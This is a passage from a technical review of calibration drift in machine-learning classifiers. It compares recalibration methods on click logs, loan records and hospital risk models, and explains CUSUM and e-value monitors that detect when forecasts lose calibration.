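| Correction | Inputs change | Class frequencies change | Label rule changes |
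|---|---|---|---|
| Online Platt scaling | Much lower error on sorted records | Adapted in simulations | Adapted in one simulation |
| Online Platt scaling, then tracking | Lower error still | Lowest error in a simulation | No test |
| Protected classification | Lower error on rotated digits and sorted records | Lower error on a constant mixture | Large error left after label swaps |
| Tracking, then recalibration | No test | No test | Low error over the whole stream |
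| MARGIN | Lowest error after coding switches, if all answers get checked | No separate test | Lower error than stated confidence when tests became stricter |

The studies seem to disagree about tracking. On the sorted records, tracking gave better calibration than hedging, a randomised method, but on the flipped labels it did much worse than randomised recalibration. The most likely explanation is that tracking was given different inputs. Gupta and Ramdas applied it to the output of online Platt scaling, which had already corrected for much of the drift. Hu and colleagues applied it directly to a fixed network, so tracking had to correct for the whole change by averaging old labels with new ones. Their stream was also far longer, which gives a randomised method time to learn. Testing online Platt scaling followed by tracking on the flipped labels would help to separate these explanations,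 although a Platt map does not fit that drift well.

These experiments are all consistent with the limit that the scores place on recalibration. *VX-One* (2026) tests corrections for a perimeter-security system. After a strong concept shift, the system's scores hardly separated the two classes: a randomly chosen positive case outscored a randomly chosen negative one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No correction fitted on earlier windows restored calibration on the following day, although the same corrections worked on a day without such a shift. A correction fitted to the new day's own labels could have calibrated the forecasts by moving them all towards the average, but the forecasts would then have been almost useless to the operator for deciding which alerts to check.

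## Evidence from time-ordered records

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the drift by sorting records, rotating digits or flipping labels. With dated records, they train a model on earlier cases and test it on later ones, so the drift is whatever change occurred in between. However, nobody knows the true label probabilities in these records, and it is often unclear which kind of drift took place.

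### Ten days of clicks

The most detailed study of this kind, Liu's (2026) *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, used a public log from the online advertising company Avazu. The log covers 40.4 million impressions (single showings of an advertisement) from 21 to 30 October 2014, 17% of which led to a click. Each forecast is the probability of a click, which bidding software multiplies by the value of a click. Forecasts that are too high therefore cost money even if they rank the advertisements correctly.

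Liu trained a logistic regression and two deep networks built for click prediction, DeepFM and DCN-v2. The deep networks are small by current standards, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Liu trained each model on five days of data, then tested it on the next four, one day at a time. The two training windows were 21 to 25 October and 22 to 26 October. Liu repeated each experiment with three random seeds to separate the effects of drift from chance variation in training.

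The models stayed fixed after training. For each test day, Liu fitted two corrections on the six hours before the test period, usually 6 p.m. to midnight the day before. On the first day after training, Liu used the first six hours for fitting and the other 18 for testing. Three models, two corrections, four days and two training windows make 48 applications per seed.

The two corrections were Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing map from scores to probabilities with the lowest squared error. Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and uses each case's label as its initial estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups and gives every case in them the average of their labels. Suppose six images, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second label is higher than the third,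 so those two images merge at 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth label, so the three images merge at 1/3. The final map assigns a probability of 0 to the first image, 1/3 to the next three and 1 to the last two.

Isotonic regression produces a staircase, and the height of each step is the event rate of the cases on it. In small samples, the end steps can easily be 0 or 1. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) gives an example with 205 patients who had enrolled years after the training group. It used them to test both corrections on a model that predicts which patients will develop Alzheimer's disease. After isotonic regression, the calibration slope (the Platt slope a still needed to correct the forecasts) was 0.14 instead of the ideal 1, so the forecasts were far too extreme. After Platt scaling, the confidence interval for the slope included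 1. Liu's six-hour slices, by contrast, held between 620,000 and a million impressions, which was plenty of data for isotonic regression.

### Error did not grow steadily with time

If drift accumulated, calibration error would rise with each day after training. It did not do so for any model. The logistic regression gives the clearest picture because its errors hardly varied between seeds:

| Training window | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
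|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–25 October | 0.0091 | 0.0116 | 0.0082 | 0.0057 |
| 22–26 October | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | 0.0073 | 0.0107 |

The lowest error in both rows fell on Wednesday 29 October, which suggests that some days are easier. But the model trained a day later had an error about 27% higher on that Wednesday, so the date does not fully explain the error. The deep networks' daily patterns also changed from seed to seed. The two windows share most of their days, so the second is a weak check on the first.

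Many published tests of click models split the data into training and test sets at random, so the models train on data from the same days they are tested on, which a deployed system cannot do. Liu found that a random split made the logistic regression look much better calibrated than it was on the day after the first training window. Its calibration error on the random test set was 55% to 62% of its error on that day, depending on the seed. For the deep networks, the ratio ranged from 55% to 104%.

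### When fresh labels made things worse

Refitting on the latest six hours gave mixed results. In the best case, isotonic regression cut DCN-v2's calibration error by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. But refitting raised the error in 14 to 17 of the 48 applications, depending on the seed, and more than doubled it in the worst case.

That case belongs to the logistic regression from the first training window. The table shows its signed bias (average forecast minus click rate) on the fitting slice and on the test period that followed, for one seed. The column "Left over" gives the bias that would remain if the correction removed exactly the slice's bias:

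| Test day | Bias, slice | Bias, test | Left over | Error, uncorrected | Error, Platt | Error, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 26 | −0.0033 | −0.0044 | −0.0011 | 0.0092 | 0.0082 | 0.0037 |
| Monday 27 | −0.0074 | −0.0080 | −0.0006 | 0.0118 | 0.0078 | 0.0103 |
| Tuesday 28 | −0.0036 | −0.0031 | +0.0005 | 0.0084 | 0.0071 | 0.0112 |
| Wednesday 29 | −0.0071 | +0.0031 | +0.0102 | 0.0054 | 0.0112 | 0.0100 |

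On Tuesday evening the forecasts were too low by 0.71 percentage points on average, so the correction raised them. On Wednesday the forecasts were already too high before correction, averaging 15.97% against a click rate of 15.66%. Adding 0.71 percentage points raises the average forecast to 16.68%. This implies a bias of 1.02 percentage points (0.0102), which is close to the calibration errors that Liu measured after the two corrections.

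A correction of this kind reduces the bias only if the slice's bias has the same sign as the test day's and is less than twice as large. Liu's rule therefore predicts harm whenever removing the slice's bias would leave a larger bias than before. The rule classified 42 of the 48 applications correctly for this seed and 46 for another, but only 33 for the third, where always predicting no harm would have got 31 right. It also requires the test day's bias, which isn't known when the correction has to be made.

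Average bias does not fully determine whether recalibration helps. On Tuesday 28 October, isotonic regression raised the error from 0.0084 to 0.0112 even though the slice's average bias nearly matched the day's. The evening's errors must have varied differently across the range of scores, and isotonic regression fitted that pattern. Evening traffic has a different mix of sites, devices and people from a whole day's traffic, so a map that suits the evening can be wrong for the following morning.

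Sampling error explains little of the harm. With a click rate of 17%, the average of 740,000 independent labels would typically be off by about 0.0004, a small fraction of the 0.0071 in the worst case. Platt scaling, which estimates only two parameters, still did the most damage there.

### How many hours to use

Liu then varied the length of the slice. A longer slice on the first day after training would leave fewer hours to test, so this comparison covers only the other three days, with 36 applications per seed. The last column averages Liu's figures over both corrections, both training windows and all seeds:

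| Slice | Typical number of impressions | Applications made worse, by seed | Average change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90,000 | 15, 15, 18 | +0.0002 |
| 3 hours | 280,000 | 16, 16, 20 | about 0 |
| 6 hours | 740,000 | 13, 14, 17 | −0.0003 |
| 12 hours | 1,860,000 | 4, 5, 3 | −0.0025 |
| 24 hours | 3,830,000 | 9, 11, 11 | −0.0020 |

Harm hardly changed between one hour and six, dropped sharply at twelve and rose again at 24. At six hours isotonic regression did harm more often than Platt scaling (25 of 54 applications against 19, over all seeds), but at twelve hours it did harm in only 2, against 10 for Platt scaling, and its average improvement was about twice as large. A flexible map seems to help once the fitting data resemble the day ahead.

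Twelve hours contain about twenty times as many impressions as one hour, so the improvement might have come from the larger sample. To check, Liu drew random samples from the twelve-hour slice, each the size of the one-hour slice. These samples kept 88% of the full slice's advantage over the single hour and did harm in 4, 7 and 4 of 36 applications. Because samples of that size have the same sampling error whether they come from one hour or twelve, the range of hours must account for most of the difference.

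The reason 24 hours did worse than twelve is less clear. Liu fitted the corrections on four separate six-hour windows from the previous day, using one seed. The afternoon window lowered the average error by 0.0018, and the evening window by 0.0003. The night and morning windows, which a 24-hour slice adds, each raised it by 0.0004. But the afternoon also had the most traffic, and each window's age is tied to its time of day, so the experiment can't separate the effects of traffic, age and time of day. The twelve-hour slice may have done better in this log because it started at noon.

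### Deciding in advance whether to recalibrate

An operator might hope to avoid harm by recalibrating only when the model looks badly calibrated on recent data. Liu chose a threshold for the error on the fitting slice using the first training window, then applied it unchanged to the second. These are the average calibration errors:

| Policy | First window | Second window |
|---|---|---|
| Never recalibrate | 0.0076 | 0.0083 |
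| Always use isotonic regression | 0.0064 | 0.0081 |
| Use it only above the threshold | 0.0063 | 0.0082 |
| Always use Platt scaling | 0.0074 | 0.0075 |

The threshold brought no benefit on the second window. Error on the slice correlated only loosely with error on the following day (about 0.39). Even the better of the two corrections changed, so choosing between them on last week's data would have meant picking the wrong one. Gates based on signed bias did slightly better, but the difference was within the variation between seeds. Liu tested all of these gates only with six-hour slices, and they might work better with twelve-hour ones.

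All these errors are small, so the harm matters less. Near a click rate of 16%, a forecast that is off by g adds about g²/0.27 to the expected log loss, so an error of 0.01 adds about 0.0004 to a log loss of roughly 0.4. None of the 48 corrections changed the log loss by more than 0.0009, and in nine of them the calibration error and the log loss moved in opposite directions. The number of harmful applications would be somewhat different if harm were measured by log loss, which is the better measure because it is a proper loss.

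Recalibration also changed profit little, by between −0.21% and +0.26%, when Liu replayed the impressions through a simulated second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the next-highest price. Small bidding errors lose little money in such an auction. If an impression is worth 0.16 and the system bids 0.17, the error matters only when the competing price lies between the two, and the loss is then at most 0.01. Doubling the error makes such losses about twice as frequent and twice as large.

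Even an isotonic map fitted to the test day's own clicks, which no real system could have, added only about 0.15 of a click's value per thousand impressions. The simulation drew its competing prices from a single fixed distribution. It did not cover software that uses the forecasts directly to plan spending, where a bias in the total would have a larger effect.

### Nine years of loans

Credit changes more slowly, and lenders wait much longer for labels. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* covers 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, 20% of which defaulted. The base model is a set of boosted decision trees, not a neural network. It was trained on loans issued before 2010 and tested separately on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

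The study compares four policies. The first leaves the model alone. The second fits an isotonic map each year to the previous year's loans, and the third retrains the model each year on the previous three. The fourth acts only when the inputs have shifted enough, and it chooses between recalibrating and retraining according to the size of the shift and the model's recent performance. A recalibration costs 1 unit and a retraining 5. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen default has a higher score than a randomly chosen repaid loan:

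| Policy | Cost | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.608 | 0.0350 | 0.1468 | 0.0321 |
| Yearly recalibration | 9 | 0.608 | 0.0259 | 0.1449 | 0.0422 |
| Yearly retraining | 45 | 0.661 | 0.0246 | 0.1400 | 0.0309 |
| Updates when triggered | 12 | 0.641 | 0.0319 | 0.1429 | 0.0286 |

Yearly recalibration achieved 87% of retraining's reduction in calibration error at a fifth of the cost. It achieved only 28% of the reduction in the Brier score, because an increasing map of the scores cannot improve the ranking of borrowers. Recalibration is therefore good value for a lender that needs only the right average risk at each score, but better distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones required retraining.

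Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average year-to-year change in calibration error. Recalibration raised volatility, and the study suggests that a new isotonic map each year overreacts to short-lived patterns. That would fit Liu's results, but nine years are too few to establish this explanation. The bootstrap intervals for the four policies overlap widely. The bootstrap also redraws the years at random, which breaks up the sequence that volatility describes. For the policy with no updates, the measured volatility of 0.0321 falls just below its 95% interval, which starts at 0.033.

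The triggered policy's results are also biased in its favor, because its thresholds came from a search over 69 settings on the same nine years. A nearby setting with one fewer recalibration had a calibration error of 0.0263 instead of 0.0319. The policy's one retraining and two recalibrations account for only 7 of its reported cost of 12 at the stated rates. The other 5 may be the initial training, which was not counted for the policy with no updates.

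A more serious practical problem is that the study treats every default as known by the end of the year the lender issued the loan. Defaults can take a year or more to appear, so a lender recalibrating for 2015 might have complete outcomes only for loans from 2013 or earlier.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far better-timed labels could reduce calibration error in other credit models, none of them deep networks. On data from a later period, the models' calibration errors were between 0.071 and 0.081. A correction that used labels from that same period reduced them to between 0.005 and 0.029. No lender could deploy this correction, because those labels arrive after the lending decisions. Still, the result shows that a simple map could have removed most of the error, and that the difficulty was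 knowing in time which map to use.

### Corrections in advertising systems

Large advertising systems have corrected their forecasts for more than a decade. Liu cites a 2013 account from Google, which describes a correction layer on top of the click model, and a 2014 account from Facebook. Facebook's engineers had trained their model on only a sample of the impressions without a click, which distorted its forecasts, and they added a correction for this.

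If training keeps every click but only a tenth of the non-clicks, the predicted odds of a click are ten times too high. An advertisement with a true click rate of 2% then gets a forecast of about 17%. A shift in the log-odds (here −2.3) corrects this exactly, as it does for label drift of a known size. Engineers need no labels to calculate the shift because they know the sampling rate.

Removing the average error may not be enough. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), an account of Google's search advertising, notes that training on the log loss usually leaves no bias over a whole validation set but often leaves bias on individual examples, which pricing depends on. *Field-aware Calibration* (2019) describes the same problem for groups, such as users with a forecast of 0.10 and a click rate of 0.15, and proposes a correction that also uses input fields. According to Liu, that paper found that Platt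 scaling and isotonic regression made calibration within groups worse on the Avazu log when the test days came after the days used for fitting.

*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a layer like isotonic regression that adjusts the scores of a language model used for ranking. The layer also takes in other features and can produce a separate probability for each of 25 positions on the results page. Including the position raised the AUC for clicks in job search from 0.67 to 0.71. The ratios of observed to expected events also moved closer to 1, but the published figures don't show how long the improvement lasted.

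*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test on live traffic, from Microsoft's search advertising. The model predicts whether an advertisement is relevant to a search, with labels from relevance judgements instead of clicks. Its output was well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.016 and 0.019 in two regions. Filters then removed many of the advertisements before the auction, and the error was about 0.08 among those that remained.

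The model had not changed, but the filters had used information beyond the score. Suppose 100 advertisements score 0.8 and 80 of them are relevant. If a filter keeps 50 and only 35 of those are relevant, the score is now 10 percentage points too high. A filter that used only the score would not have this effect, because it could not select for irrelevant advertisements among those with the same score.

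Somani and colleagues fitted one isotonic map to about 500,000 labelled advertisements that had passed the filters during an earlier week. In a 20-day randomised test on 5% of searches, the map reduced the error before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The system showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer advertisements in these regions, respectively. Users clicked on a larger share of them, and revenue did not change significantly.

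A correction based on week-old labels worked well here, while one based on labels a few hours old often failed on the Avazu log. The size of the bias probably explains much of the difference. The scores at Microsoft were too high by 7 to 8 percentage points, so a change of one point from day to day would hardly matter. On the Avazu log the bias was usually below one point, so a similar change could reverse its sign. Somani and colleagues still advise refitting the map periodically, partly because the correction itself changes which advertisements reach the auction. They compared one map with no map and did not test how often to refit.

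### Drift in hospital risk models

Clinical researchers call the gradual loss of calibration "calibration drift". A standard example is EuroSCORE, a logistic model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* attributes the drift to rapid improvements in outcomes, which would make it concept drift.

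Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven types of model on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions over the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew most for the regressions and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. If this had been pure label drift, shifting the log-odds by −0.23 would have corrected the forecasts, lowering one of 20% to about 16.5%. But Davis and colleagues also found changes in how the predictors related to the outcome, and these affected the models differently.

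*Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, based on more than 220,000 patients, found some calibration drift in every model, including neural networks. The neural network in a follow-up had hidden layers of only 90 and 36 units, according to *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models"*, so this work provides little evidence about large networks.

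In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of deep network behind language models, to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They used one case for every five controls in training, although delirium and sepsis affect only 1% to 2% of patients, and the raw forecasts were too high. They applied Platt scaling once and then tested the models on later years, up to 2021.

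The models' ability to rank patients did not change significantly. Calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital, mainly at high predicted risks, and slightly for sepsis at the other. It stayed stable for kidney injury at both. The average calibration error hardly showed the drift, probably because so few patients have a high predicted risk. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the labels contributed to the drift. Laboratory criteria defined kidney injury, while the other two diagnoses depended on billing codes, and coding habits change. If they are right, part of the drift came from changes in record-keeping rather than in the patients. An analysis of clinical decisions found no significant loss of benefit in any year.

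Pretraining on more records does not clearly improve calibration. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, pretrained deep networks on patient records from Stanford and fitted logistic regressions to their outputs. With training data from 2009–2012 and test data from later years up to 2021, the pretrained networks generally ranked patients better than a simpler model did, but their calibration was sometimes better and sometimes worse.

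*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports a much smaller study, in which a transformer trained on 210 cases had a calibration error of 0.058 in cross-validation and 0.353 on the 2024 cohort. Isotonic regression then reduced the error to about zero. This method always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, because it sets each predicted probability to the event rate among the cases given that probability. The near-zero error therefore suggests that the study fitted and tested the recalibration on the same patients, so it is poor evidence that recalibration worked.

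Systems in daily use can lose calibration within months. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. In the system that predicts transfer to intensive care, the calibration slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards. With a slope of 0.71 and no other miscalibration, events forecast at 90% would happen 83% of the time. The system's AUC fell much less, from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. The drift was associated with more missing inputs and later-arriving data, and changes in the patient population explained less of it. Kopanitsa does not name the neural networks or other models used in the four systems.

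### When labels are scarce

Hospitals cannot use the click study's twelve-hour window because they have far fewer labels. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a window of the latest 2,000 COVID-19 patients and moved it forward 500 patients at a time. If 15% of patients die, the death rate in a sample of 2,000 typically differs from the true rate by about 0.008, which is as large as the calibration error of a typical model in the Avazu study. A hospital can therefore quickly correct only large drifts. The drift in New York's first wave was large, and the updated models, none of which was a deep network, stayed better calibrated than their original versions.

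When data is scarce, changing fewer parameters is an advantage. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any updating was better than none. Recalibration worked best with frequent updates that used only the latest data, and the length of the data window made little difference. Refitting the whole model often needed far more data to do as well.

Many clinical models may not need constant recalibration. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated each one when monitoring showed a loss of calibration. The model for deaths needed two recalibrations, the one for pneumonia four, and the one for readmissions six. Recalibration kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. The readmission model regained both calibration and accuracy.

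Waiting for labels also limits how often a hospital can usefully update a classifier. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the outcome became known after one to three days for intensive care transfers and after two to eight weeks for one diagnostic tool.

The studies of these records all corrected calibration by periodically refitting on a batch of labels, and none tested online Platt scaling or another method that updates after each label. The harm on the Avazu log may therefore overstate the risk of online updating. Liu's correction carried Tuesday evening's bias through all of Wednesday, whereas an online method would have begun to adjust early on Wednesday morning, as click labels arrived. It might also have lagged behind the daily cycle, adapting to night traffic just as morning traffic began. The Avazu log could settle this only in part, because its timestamps are recorded to the hour. The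 two largest public datasets are also several years old, with the clicks ending in 2014 and the loans in 2018.

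## Detecting that calibration has been lost

An operator who refits a correction on a fixed schedule may do so when nothing has changed, or long after something has. A monitor instead uses the incoming forecasts and labels to decide whether calibration has been lost. It sequentially tests the hypothesis that each event has its forecast probability p_t, given everything known at the time of the forecast. The test does not need access to the network or its inputs.

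An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who checks a stable model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year. If each test used only that day's data, the expected number of false alarms over the year would be about 18.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small pieces of evidence until they pass a limit. The version that Franck and colleagues designed compares each forecast p_t with an alternative q_t, the probability that would be correct if calibration had been lost in a particular way. The user chooses the alternative from the Platt family, for example by doubling or halving the odds. After each label, the chart computes

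W_t = log(q_t / p_t) if the event happened, or log((1 − q_t) / (1 − p_t)) if it did not

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t).

W_t is positive when the alternative gave the label a higher probability than the forecast did. Suppose the stewards at the nature preserve want to know if vehicles have become rarer than forecast, and choose the alternative that halves the odds:

| Step | Forecast p | Alternative q | Image shows | W | S |
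|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.667 | Truck | −0.182 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.429 | Deer | +0.357 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.818 | Deer | +0.598 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.176 | Truck | −0.531 | 0.424 |

At step 1 the sum would have been negative, so the chart resets it to zero. Without resets, a long calibrated period would push the sum far below zero, and a later failure would not show until the sum had climbed back up.

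The size of W_t depends on the forecast, so the alarm limit has to change from step to step. At each step, Franck and colleagues draw thousands of artificial labels from p_t and use each one to update a simulated sum. They set the limit so that a share α of the simulated sums exceeds it, and carry forward only the sums below it. If a calibrated system has had no alarm so far, its chance of a false alarm at the next step is then about α, whatever its forecasts.

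With α = 0.005, a false alarm should come after 200 steps on average. The simulated averages were slightly longer, which Franck and colleagues attribute to the labels being discrete. At step 1 of the example, for instance, the forecast is 0.8, so the sum can only be 0 or 0.511. A calibrated system produces 0.511 a fifth of the time, so the limit is also 0.511. The sum cannot exceed that limit, so no alarm is possible at that step.

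The table gives the average number of steps to an alarm:

| True state | 1 label per step | 3 labels per step |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, chart set for doubled odds | 234 | 212 |
| Calibrated, chart set for doubled log-odds | 225 | 207 |
| Odds doubled | 37 | 20 |
| Odds halved | 38 | 19 |
| Log-odds doubled | 43 | 18 |
| Log-odds halved | 28 | 16 |

Across all settings, including those with a random number of labels per step, the averages ranged from 205 to 234 steps for calibrated forecasts and from 14 to 43 for miscalibrated ones. These conditions favoured the chart, because its alternative always matched the true change and the changes were large. When forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the simulation, doubling the odds creates an average gap of 0.11 between the forecast and the true probability. A shift in the log-odds a tenth as large would give about a hundredth as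 much evidence per label, so the chart would take far longer to detect biases like those on the Avazu log.

The averages also hide early false alarms. With one label per step, a tenth of the calibrated runs had a false alarm within about 40 steps, roughly as long as the chart took to detect a real change. A smaller α makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

### Birds and airplanes

Franck and colleagues trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals, using the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images that show neither birds nor airplanes. They recalibrated it on 2,500 other images, also without birds or airplanes, and then began monitoring. The first 3,500 monitored images still included no birds or airplanes, but half of the images after that showed one or the other.

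The chart raised no alarm before the change and raised one at step 3,533, on the 33rd image after the change. With α set to 0.00001, the probability of a false alarm in those 33 steps was about 0.03%. In a comparison run, where training and recalibration included every subtype, the chart raised no alarm in 7,500 images. The delay was measured on a single stream, in which the new subtypes arrived suddenly and in large numbers. Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay if new subtypes appear only occasionally.

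The chart that raised the alarm used halved log-odds as its alternative hypothesis. A chart for doubled odds also detected the change, but the charts for halved odds and doubled log-odds did not. Someone who doesn't know how calibration will fail should therefore run several charts, each with a smaller α to keep the total false-alarm rate down.

The chart was useless for detecting drift when applied to the network's overconfident raw scores, because the sum grew without limit whether or not new subtypes appeared.

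### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of forecasts but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point is invalid, because the data influenced the decision to stop. If the forecaster waits for the full year, an opposite bias in the second half may hide the first bias.

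Their solution uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. For yes-or-no events, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, use the same ratio as the CUSUM chart, without the logarithm: q/p if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. When the true probability is p, the expected ratio is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

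Each ratio is the payoff of a bet of 1 against the forecast. The product of the ratios is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything at each step, much as the weights in protected classification record how well each map's bets have done. In the four-step example, the ratios are 0.833, 1.429, 1.818 and 0.588, and their product is 1.27. By Ville's inequality, if the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that this product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor can therefore check the product after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

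The CUSUM chart limits the rate of false alarms rather than the overall probability of one, so at α = 0.005 a calibrated system has a 99% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 steps. A limit on the rate may be enough for a system that runs for years and restarts its monitor after each alarm, but a lifetime limit is more useful if each alarm takes the system out of service.

Limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream slows detection, because the gambler can lose wealth before the drift begins. Suppose every forecast is 0.8 and the gambler always bets that the odds should be halved. While the forecasts are calibrated, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.044 per label on average, or about 218 over 5,000 labels. If the event rate then drops to 0.667, the logarithm rises by about 0.049 per label on average, so the wealth takes about 4,500 labels to return to its starting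 value.

Starting a new bet at every step avoids this. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) show that if each bet starts with 1 and the detector raises an alarm when their total reaches 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, with no need for simulation. To limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, all the bets together must instead start with no more than 1, so later bets start with very little. Farran starts the bet at step s with 1/(s(s + 1)). At step 5,000 that is about 1 in 25 million, and in the example the bet needs about 350 labels to grow to 1. A bet started at step 50,000 would need about 95 more. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that limiting the probability of a false alarm often delays detection.

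The CUSUM chart's simulated limits are only approximate under online recalibration. They treat the forecasts as fixed, but an updated correction makes each forecast depend on earlier labels. The product of e-values remains valid because each bet has to be fair only given the past. For the same reason, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses an e-value monitor on 500 consecutive estimates from a robot, which are too closely related for ordinary tests.

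Henzi and colleagues let the gambler learn what to bet on by setting q with isotonic regression on other cases, so the user doesn't have to specify how calibration might fail. They applied the test to forecasts of credit card defaults in Taiwan and found clear evidence of miscalibration. The usual Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed events in bins, gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for the same forecasts, depending on how the bins were chosen. But in simulations the new test detected miscalibration less often than Hosmer–Lemeshow did.

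Late labels require a further correction. When outcomes arrive h steps after the forecast, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, split the cases into h interleaved sequences and compute a separate product for each. They average the highest value each product has reached and multiply the alarm threshold by e · log h (e ≈ 2.718). For monthly forecasts made a year ahead (h = 12), the threshold rises from 20 to 135. A stream of 1,000 images per day with labels a week late would need 7,000 sequences, each gaining only one case per week, so the method suits slow series much better.

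Grob and colleagues tested inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One family of models was overconfident, and its failures were concentrated in periods such as the US financial crisis and the post-pandemic rise in euro-area inflation. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes.

### After an alarm

The quickest response is to recalibrate on recent labels. Franck and colleagues advise against doing this automatically and would first ask whether someone has updated the model, the conditions have changed or new kinds of object have appeared. With the birds and airplanes, for example, a new correction could restore average calibration, but only retraining could teach the network to recognise the new subtypes.

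An alarm also gives little information about which correction to apply. In the CIFAR-10 test, only 33 labels arrived between the change and the alarm, and an estimate of an event rate near 75% from that many labels is typically off by about 7.5 percentage points. Those labels also tend to exaggerate the change, because the alarm goes off when the evidence happens to be strong, so a correction fitted to them alone could easily overshoot.

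If a faulty camera or a new labelling rule caused the loss of calibration, the operator should deal with that before changing any calibration map. Retraining makes sense when refinement has worsened, and recalibration makes sense when the scores still separate the classes well.

Waiting for an alarm is not always better than following a schedule. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two in 3,933 runs with a linear classifier and a limited number of retrainings. On synthetic data, with the classifier fixed between retrainings, these were the accuracies after the drift:

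| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% |
| Retrain when recent error passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Retrain when a drift detector fires | 61.4% | 55.2% |

The error threshold used up most of its retrainings responding to noise before the drift began, and the detector often missed gradual changes. When the drift switched back and forth, both alarm-based policies did slightly better than the schedule, but the difference was not significant. Dasari measured accuracy, not calibration, so these results are only indirect evidence about when to recalibrate. They agree with the click data, where recalibrating only above an error threshold did not help.

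### When adaptation hides the drift

A monitor needs errors to persist long enough to accumulate evidence, but an adaptive model removes those errors as it learns. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, using adaptive random forests, which are groups of decision trees that learn from each label and replace outdated trees. They monitored classification errors with CUSUM-type detectors. On simulated financial series, one detector found 932 of 1,080 changes when monitoring a single tree without a drift-replacement mechanism, but none when monitoring an adaptive forest.

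The evidence available to the detector is roughly the rise in the error rate multiplied by how long it lasts. If errors rise by 33 percentage points, a detector with a limit of 50 and an allowance of 0.01 per step needs about 156 steps at that level, but the forest recovered sooner. Larger changes can be harder to detect because they make the forest adapt faster. With a limit of 25, the detector caught 92% of rises of about 33 points but only 4% of rises of 50 points.

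ADWIN, a detector that compares two parts of a sliding window, found 1,063 of the 1,080 changes in the adaptive forest. But these series had no classification errors before the change, so any error stood out. In Dasari's synthetic data, about 24% of predictions were wrong before the drift. With a classifier that learned from every label, ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of 27 initial configurations with gradual drift. Accuracy didn't suffer, because the updates had already adapted the classifier to the drift.

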